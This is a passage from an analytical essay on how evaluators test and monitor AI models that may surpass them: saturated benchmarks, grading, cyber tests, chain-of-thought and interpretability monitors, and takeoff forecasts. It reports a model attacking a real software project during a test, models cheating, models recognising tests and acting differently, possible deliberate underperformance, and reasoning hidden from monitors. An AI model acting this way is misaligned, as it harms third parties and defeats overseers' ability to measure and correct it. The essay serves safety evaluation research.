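These results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that AI can far outperform people only where speed matters, because mathematicians had more than a century to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics resembles chess, with exact rules and long chains of reasoning that machines handle better. That distinction is reasonable, but it extends the exception well beyond games. The exception would also cover parts of software security, because an attack on a program either works or doesn't, and an AI can practise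 on its own copy of the program. Sotala listed cyberwarfare as one of the abilities that would be enough for a catastrophe.

Success in mathematics doesn't imply a similar margin over people in other research. In METR's tests, models did badly at designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, tasks that lack a quick and reliable way to check whether an answer is good.

The famous results also come from a field where failure does little harm. If an AI has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem and a company lets it try a thousand, the company should expect about ten successes, and few people will hear about the other 990 attempts. An AI with a 1% chance of seizing power would probably fail at its first attempt, and people would then try to prevent a second. A list of successes therefore gives little information about how reliable the AI would be on a single occasion.

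Strategy and politics, unlike mathematics, involve opponents who react, conceal things and form alliances. Games also have opponents, but KataGo's defeats show how badly even a superhuman player can do against one that behaves unexpectedly. A plan to gain political power would also have to work on real officials and voters, and an AI can't practise on them millions of times. The forecasting results suggest that in the summer of 2026 the best AI systems understood political events about as well as professional forecasters did, but a system that can predict what a government will do may not be able to change it.

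Physical action adds delays that intelligence can only partly shorten. An AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but a trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years. Better predictions could reduce the number of failed trials, and more laboratories could run experiments in parallel. Both depend on resources that people control at present, and AI gains them mainly when people hand them over.

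## Testing and monitoring models that match or outperform their examiners

A won chess game, a resolved forecast and a computer-checked proof all show who did better without anyone having to judge the work. A company about to release a model rarely has such clear evidence of how capable the model is, what harm it could do and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Every method of finding out depends on examiners providing something that they may be unable to provide once the model is capable enough.

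| Method | What examiners need | How a more capable model can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmarks | Questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, with reliable answers | It gets everything right, or knows better than the answer key |
| Expert grading | Graders who can tell good work from bad | Its work is beyond the graders' understanding |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Tasks hard enough to fail, and a model that tries its best | It passes the hardest task, or recognises the test and holds back |
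| Reading its written reasoning | Reasoning that the model has to write down and people can follow | It no longer needs to write its steps down, or people can't follow them |
| Reading its internal activity | A reliable translation into ideas that people understand | Its activity has no good translation |

These methods also fail for reasons unrelated to a capability margin. Examiners run out of time, disagree with each other or can't publish what they saw, and would have the same problems with a model less capable than they are. More time, people or access would solve many of these problems, but might not help much when the model is far more capable than its examiners.

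### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025. At the time, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

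Elo ratings make the loss easier to see. If each problem counts as an opponent and all the problems are equally hard, a model that solves 5% is rated about 510 points below them, and one that solves 97.6% is rated about 640 points above. Tier 4 could therefore measure a gain of about 1,150 points, but not much more. If a model solves all 50 problems on another test, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on such problems is at least 94%, which puts it at least 480 points above them. But a saturated benchmark sets no maximum for the model's ability, so its actual lead could be 500 points or 5,000.

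Safety arguments often depend on knowing the upper limit of a model's abilities. A company can argue that a model is too weak to cause some kind of harm as long as the model fails at tasks easier than causing that harm. Once the model passes all of those tasks, the company can no longer make this argument, even if the model is still far from being able to cause the harm.

Examiners can write harder tests, but these are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's time-horizon measurements. Having two skilled people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours in total and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of inventing the tasks. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost a hundred thousand dollars.

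METR has already had trouble measuring a model because its test tasks were too short. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 received an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, longer than most of the tasks used to measure it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate could hardly distinguish a model that can handle tasks taking a person most of a working day from one that can handle tasks taking more than a working week.

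METR then added longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 600 hours in about 16 months. A person working full time needs about 3.6 months to do 600 hours of work, so by then the horizon would double in the time a person takes to finish one task of that length. Examiners could estimate how long people would take instead of timing them, as METR already does for some tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that some of these are tasks that no human tester completed. But an estimate is weaker evidence than a timed attempt, and it is least reliable for the tasks furthest beyond what people have done.

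Even an unsaturated benchmark may not show how large a margin is. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that scores can usually rank models correctly but can't show how much better one is than another. A rise from 60% to 70% might reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one, depending on what the extra questions required. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters far more than any later improvement.

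Benchmarks can also make models look more capable than they are, because examiners prefer tasks that a computer can score, and companies find it easiest to train models on those tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may have sped up less on work whose answers are harder to check. Naam attributes the gap between benchmark horizons and real work inside OpenAI to the same preference for clear-cut tasks. A saturated benchmark can hide how far a model exceeds people at one kind of work and also make it look superhuman at work where it still needs supervision.

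### When the answer key comes from people

Mathematicians can get around saturation by giving models unsolved problems, because a proof checker can confirm an answer that nobody knew in advance. Most fields have no such check. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines an examiner in 1970 who asks grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. The grades would have ranked the programs correctly for decades, until the programs started to play winning moves that grandmasters thought were mistakes. People know how good today's programs are because the programs play each other, but there is no equivalent contest for medical advice.

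Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, doctors find 80 of the cases on the patients' scans, and the doctors' findings are used as the answer key. A program that copies the doctors gets a perfect score while missing 20 patients. A better program finds 95 cases, including all 80 that the doctors found, but the other 15 count as false alarms, so it scores lower than the program that copies the doctors.

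In this case someone could discover the mistake by checking a year later which patients had developed cancer. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother, and thinks treatment advice is even harder to check. If an AI recommended a drug that doctors considered unsafe, they would reject the advice and never learn whether it was right. A clinical trial could settle the question by comparing patients' survival, but someone would have to let the AI overrule the doctors for some patients. The margin makes grading unreliable here. Measuring outcomes would fix this, but it takes longer and may require people to accept risks they can't assess.

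Manheim also gives the example of self-driving cars. Their accident records show that they are safer than human drivers, but not how much safer they could be, because they must obey speed limits designed for people. An objective outcome can therefore show that a system outperforms people without showing by how much.

### Grading safety research

Experts' opinions are especially important in AI safety research, where many proposals concern future systems that nobody can yet test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith regards automating this research as one of the most important uses of AI for safety. But if AI systems produce the proposals, someone has to decide which are worth pursuing.

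In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could make that choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the two pairs' preferences.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched only an estimated 53% of the time. Afterwards, preferences they held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the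 time.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice of proposal on about 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so its score is weak evidence that any of them did better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near 50%. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported a rerun in November with newer models. Two of these scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra tended to choose the proposal that the researchers had rejected.

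A score of this kind measures agreement, so it can't show that a model has better judgement than the researchers. If the recorded preferences are right a share k of the time, and a model is right a share m of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, the two agree

km + (1 − k)(1 − m)

of the time. Suppose k is 80%. A model that is right 70% of the time then scores 62%, and a model that is always right scores only 80%, barely more than the researchers' own 77%. Nobody could tell from its score that it had left them far behind.

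That doesn't explain why today's models score badly, though, because a model with excellent judgement should score close to 80%, not 50%, unless the researchers' preferences were nearly worthless. The more serious weaknesses of *TASTE* at present are that experts disagree and that 92 pairs are too few to compare models precisely. A commenter on the LessWrong version also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More graders, pairs and time would help with all of these problems, so they don't come from the margin.

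*TastyBench* tries to avoid expert grading by asking models to predict which papers researchers will cite fastest. Models were bad at this too. But citations also depend on fashion, and *TastyBench* acknowledges that they are probably a flawed measure of good research.

Grading a model's work becomes harder as the model approaches the level of the experts grading it. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rated the evaluations that models designed a year ago as "clearly below the bar", but rated those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Experts are more likely to disagree about a borderline proposal than a useless one, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends in such work will remain difficult to establish.

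### Safety research that a benchmark can grade

Models did much better at safety research when nobody had to judge their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten faults to reduce, mostly in small models. The faults included deception, flattery and hiding uncertainty. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour and received a score. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

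Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark measured how much of the gap the new method closed between the original model and a perfect result, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. They therefore gained little by solving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. For example, a method that scores 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. If it scores zero on either, its geometric mean is zero.

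The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. They improved behaviour in almost every case in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the fault. When agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over in this way.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. But the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and learned from the scores, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the scores. Picking the best of so many attempts also exaggerates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error typically moved a score by two points,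 the highest score would on average be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and AI.

The agents had little need to judge proposals well, because benchmark scores showed which ones worked. An agent that can't tell a good idea from a bad one can still find a good one by trying 150 ideas, especially when it costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. This explains how models can score near chance on *TASTE* and still produce useful safety research. It also suggests that automated research will advance fastest on faults that people already know how to measure.

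People still had to make sure that the agents got their scores without cheating. The agents produced far more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to describe its method before seeing the result, and a separate copy of Claude checked the code against the description. As long as the checker is reliable, this works when agents produce more code than people can check, but not when the code is too complicated for people to understand. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* warns that such code could make it very difficult to tell whether models are acting as intended.

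### Tests of dangerous abilities

A test of dangerous abilities can be easier to score than a research proposal. In a simulated cyberattack, the model either takes control of the network or doesn't, so examiners can score the attempt without understanding the model's method. They still need a network difficult enough to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has struggled to keep its cyberattack tests difficult. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the hardest network in every completed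 run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

AISI hadn't deliberately left any way into the network, but the models found routes in, so the test could detect an ability that its designers hadn't anticipated. But since both models always succeeded, AISI can't tell from these results which is more capable or how much harder a network would have to be to stop them.

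The result may also overstate the danger to a real company. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also asked for versions without safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public couldn't expect the same help from the released models. In Sotala's terms, the test measured the models' margin over a well-built but unattended network, and their margin over a company with alert defenders who also have AI could be much smaller.

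A model's failures are informative only if examiners let it try often enough. If a model fails all 20 of its attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so 50 attempts would cost about $8,400.

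Outside testers often have little time to make enough attempts. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, received the model on 26 October. It delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. SecureBio found no large jump in biological ability, but an early version without its outer filters rarely refused one set of harmful requests, although the versions with full safeguards refused them throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

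SecureBio could find this fault without being better at biology than the model, because it knew in advance which requests the model ought to refuse. Its main constraint was time. Testers who have enough time may still be unable to share their evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't fully check METR's reasoning, for a reason unrelated to the model's ability.

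### Models that recognise a test

Examiners also have to assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would outside it. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the extreme failure of this assumption, but a model doesn't need a long-term plan to behave differently when it recognises an artificial situation. *Stated values, revealed habits* notes that researchers at Anthropic and AISI, among others, have seen models recognise tests more often. Some models then give the answer they think the examiner wants.

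During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. AISI had given the model internet access and run it without its cyber safeguards. AISI's own analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

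The improvement in the newer models is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves a share r of the time when it thinks a situation is real, but always behaves well when it recognises a test, which it does a share a of the time. Examiners then see misbehaviour in

(1 − a) × r

of their tests. If r is 40% and the model never recognises a test, they see misbehaviour 40% of the time. If a later model misbehaves in only 20% of tests, developers may have halved r. But r may also be unchanged, and the model may simply have recognised half the tests.

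Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a rough estimate of a. The model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and act as it would have anyway. In the replayed scenario, stating that the target was a real person didn't make Mythos 5 attack less, as it should have if the model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real. But the model might not have believed the statement.

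Mythos 5's separate answers about harm reveal a different weakness in testing, one that isn't caused by a gap in ability between model and examiner. An examiner who only asked the model about its values would have learned that it disapproved of an attack, but not that it was willing to carry it out. People also break rules they say they believe in, so a questionnaire alone wouldn't be enough to hire a security guard.

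Whether a model can recognise a test depends on a specific gap, between its skill at spotting a fake and its examiners' skill at making one. A model much less capable than its examiners overall could still notice that a supposed company has three employees, no old emails and a password in the first folder it opens. Examiners can improve their tests by copying the details of real work, but a more capable model will require better copies. Testing on real systems would remove the problem, but as the July test showed, it exposes people outside the test to the consequences. MIRI's objection also applies here, since no examiner can safely give a model a real opportunity to take over the world.

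A model that recognises a test of its abilities might also fail on purpose to appear less dangerous than it is, so a low score alone would not show that the model lacks the ability. To rule out deliberate failure, examiners need evidence about why the model failed, and they have mostly looked for it in what the model writes while it works.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to read this reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the system helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases in which the model had cheated. METR asked OpenAI further questions to confirm that the results weren't misleading, and expected that extending the approach to more capable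 models would take considerable work.

The method works only if the model has to write down the thoughts that matter, and the newest evidence suggests that models increasingly don't have to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra also compromised AISI's hardest network, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not do, so in this case the more dangerous model is harder to monitor.

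A simplified example shows why greater ability could have this effect. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model can do only a certain number internally before it has to write down an intermediate result. If it can do two steps at a time, it writes down four intermediate results before the answer. If it can do five, it writes down one, and if it can do all ten, it writes down none. As ability grows, the reasoning for short problems disappears from the text first. A week-long plan would still leave many traces, but a decision to fail a test on purpose might take only a step or two and so leave none.

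This change depends on the model's absolute level of ability, not on the examiner's. A brilliant examiner learns no more than a mediocre one from reasoning that the model never wrote. Written reasoning could therefore stop being informative while the model is still less capable than its examiners at most things.

A model that outperformed its examiners would add a separate problem, which is that people couldn't follow its reasoning even if it wrote everything down. They could ask for an explanation, but they would have to trust that it matched the reasoning. Using another AI to read the reasoning helps with the volume of text, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5, and might help with difficult ideas if the second AI is capable enough. According to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR planned to study how the reliability of such monitors changes with ability.

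Developers have some influence over how much of its reasoning a model writes out. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, humans keep control partly because the company builds systems whose reasoning people can read. A company might have to accept a less capable or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable, and it would be under pressure not to do so if its competitors didn't.

### Reading a model's internal activity

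If a model's text no longer contains its reasoning, examiners can look inside the model instead. A neural network turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent.

For years, the more ambitious interpretability researchers hoped to explain a whole network part by part. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has now moved away from this aim towards work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams still study the inside of models, but they now choose problems on which partial understanding is already useful.

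Researchers disagree about how much of a network people could eventually understand. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in October 2026 that networks are much easier to read than most researchers believe. In one example, Cammarata found that a neuron in an early image-recognition network responds to a V shape that cars and cats have in common. The neuron had looked like evidence that a single neuron mixes unrelated ideas, because it responds to both. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports sceptical replies from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

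Interpretability was hard long before AI matched people at anything important, so the difficulty so far has little to do with the gap between AI and human ability. The early network was far less capable than people, who can easily recognise cars and cats, but they couldn't read it because it was large and nobody had designed it to be readable. Better tools might therefore make a highly capable model easier to read than a weaker one is today.

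One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers developed to show which concepts a model is using partway through its work. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The researchers calculate how small changes in one layer's activity would affect what the model writes later, and average the results over many texts. This gives them a fixed rule for translating that layer's activity into words. For example, a model asked which currency people use in the country with the Eiffel Tower might answer "the euro" without writing "France", but a good lens should still show "France" in one of the middle layers.

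Some pieces of text add mostly noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activity into groups, calculating a separate table for each group and giving little weight to the groups that produced poor readings. The new version more reliably found the intermediate ideas that models used in their reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

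Anthropic now monitors its released models with systems built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools also help explain incidents. According to Lindsey, investigations such as Anthropic's study of the July test often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written text may not reveal.

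A monitor has to be extremely accurate before a company can rely on it alone, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 out of a million conversations involve a dangerous plan, and a monitor catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm in one harmless conversation out of a thousand. It will catch nine plans, miss one, and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 will be real. Such a monitor would be a useful second check on a model that was already fairly trustworthy, but a poor substitute for trustworthiness. These numbers would be the same for a model that was no more capable than people.

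A capability margin matters more when researchers test whether the translation is correct. They can test it with a question about the Eiffel Tower because they know the model has to use the concept of France. With a problem no person can solve, they don't know which ideas the model should be using, so they can't tell a faithful translation from a plausible mistake. They could test the lens on easier problems and hope it remains accurate on harder ones, much as the supervisors in the weak-to-strong experiments hoped a model would generalise correctly. But a very capable model might use concepts that people have no words for, and a lens that can only produce human words would show the closest ones.

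## Forecasts of how long AI stays near human level

People can test a tool that reads a model's internal activity only on problems they already understand. Developers therefore have to do much of this testing while AI is still near human level. The length of that period limits how many mistakes they can find and correct.

If a safety team needs six months to build a monitor, run it on real work and learn from its failures, it can make six attempts in three years but only one in nine months. AI could shorten only part of each attempt. If four of the six months are research, which AI makes ten times faster, and the other two are spent waiting to see how the monitor performs, an attempt takes 2.4 months and the team can make three in nine months. Faster research also can't remove the time it takes to pass laws and build institutions.

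### Models of takeoff

In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from near-human to superintelligent. The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Davidson's best guess was that effective compute would have to grow 10,000-fold between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model's median estimate of the time between the two was about three years, which implies average growth of about 21.5-fold a year.

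As the AI Futures Project explains, Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks. Each task that AI takes over adds to the research effort, which improves the software and helps AI take over the next task. The model is now mostly of historical interest. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040, but hardware and software both improved faster than expected, and with newer data it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

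The AI Futures Model has three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, which can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The original version estimated when this would happen by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a guess of the horizon such a system would need. The second stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human's research taste. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, or if its taste improves quickly. It is longer if researchers lack the computing power to run experiments, because coding an experiment faster doesn't help if no chips are free to run it.

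In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it is superintelligent. A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of ability to take less time than the one before. New ideas become harder to find, which slows the doublings, but the AI's research judgment also improves, so it learns more from each experiment. If that judgment improves quickly enough, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of chips. Otherwise, progress can slow down until the company gets more chips.

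The balance between these two effects makes an enormous difference. In this example, superintelligence is five doublings away and the first takes a year.

| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for all five |
|---|---|
| Half as long | 23 months |
| 80% as long | 40 months |
| The same | 60 months |
| 25% longer | 98 months |

Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, published estimates in December 2025. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder, and a 43% chance that it would arrive within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. On the adjusted estimates, a safety plan that needed three years between those two milestones would have a 60% chance of running out of time.

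The near-human period might be shorter than this interval, because an automated coder could still be much worse than people at other work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped build the model, trusted its forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of when AI would reach the earlier milestones, because researchers understand intelligence explosions poorly. The project has since added to the model the time needed to train a new AI system before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

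A model by Davidson and Houlden also estimates whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more computing power. It relies mainly on how quickly researchers have reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project prefers to estimate research taste, which it expects to drive most of any intelligence explosion. Past efficiency gains are easier to measure, but they came mostly from human researchers, and AI researchers might find improvements at a different rate.

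### METR's assessment of Anthropic

When the project published these estimates, outsiders had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research inside the leading companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, provided some. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

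The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress at the old rate in one year. The data included unreleased models, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

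Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The index also mostly covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers had seen "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

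Anthropic redacted evidence that included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Which interpretation is right matters for forecasting because a speed-up from AI can grow as AI improves, while one from a single new training method may not.

METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

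### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, reasons backwards from the doubled pace. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each usually contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software usually contributes two thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

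Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

software speed-up = √(increase in labour × increase in experiment compute).

With the same experiment compute, doubling the rate of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Working faster also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. This is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff have reported informally.

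The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, doubling the rate of software progress would take about 2.7 times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take about ten times as much. Neither figure accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

The staff's estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

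Code output can also be a misleading measure of overall productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If coding used to take half their time, doing it eight times faster would make them about 1.8 times as productive overall, and even instant coding would only double their productivity. A tenfold gain would require AI to speed up nearly all their other work too, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

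### How the forecasts have changed

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts substantially, for the third time in a year. The model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model pushed the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. Most of that change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research, and much less came from new evidence about AI.

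The next big change was back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only even odds that the more advanced superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

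Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4% in even the project's most aggressive forecast. Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Lifland and colleagues made the new forecast by keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in these simulations was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because the simulations that fitted both figures had slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

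These methods agree fairly well, but most use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could skew several of their results at once. The filtering also relies on a small minority of the model's simulations. If a model gave an outcome less than a 4% chance and it happened, the model may be wrong in ways that choosing among its simulations can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

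Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If the superhuman AI researcher arrived in mid-2027 and AI reached this second milestone by December, the two would be about six months apart, and superintelligence would be a further step.

Forecasters can also revise too far. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative. In November, METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the January forecast now looks better than it did in March.

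Some forecasters have changed their views more. Christiano once argued for a slow takeoff, but *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), suggested only that AI might match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade.

These forecasts have shifted by years within months, so they don't justify much confidence in any particular date. Most recent changes have made them earlier, but the one in December 2025 made them later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

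### Does an earlier start mean a shorter period?

Most of these revisions concern when the near-human period will begin or how soon AI will take over AI research, and less how quickly superintelligence will follow. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats these as separate questions. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but thinks an intelligence explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely than he did before.

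Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings are strong evidence for the first step, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large increase in useful work. They also count against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more computing power, since the pace of progress roughly doubled and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

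But a shortage of hardware could still limit progress later. A company with ten times as much research labour may have enough chips to test its best ideas, but with a thousand times as much, it may have far more ideas than it can test. Some improvements might also work only in larger models than the company can yet train, so its AI researchers would have to wait for more hardware.

On the third step, Davidson thinks some recent progress came from research becoming more productive, for example through better reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. If so, a given amount of effort produces more progress than Davidson had believed. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should become more confident in this step, because something else must have sped up progress.

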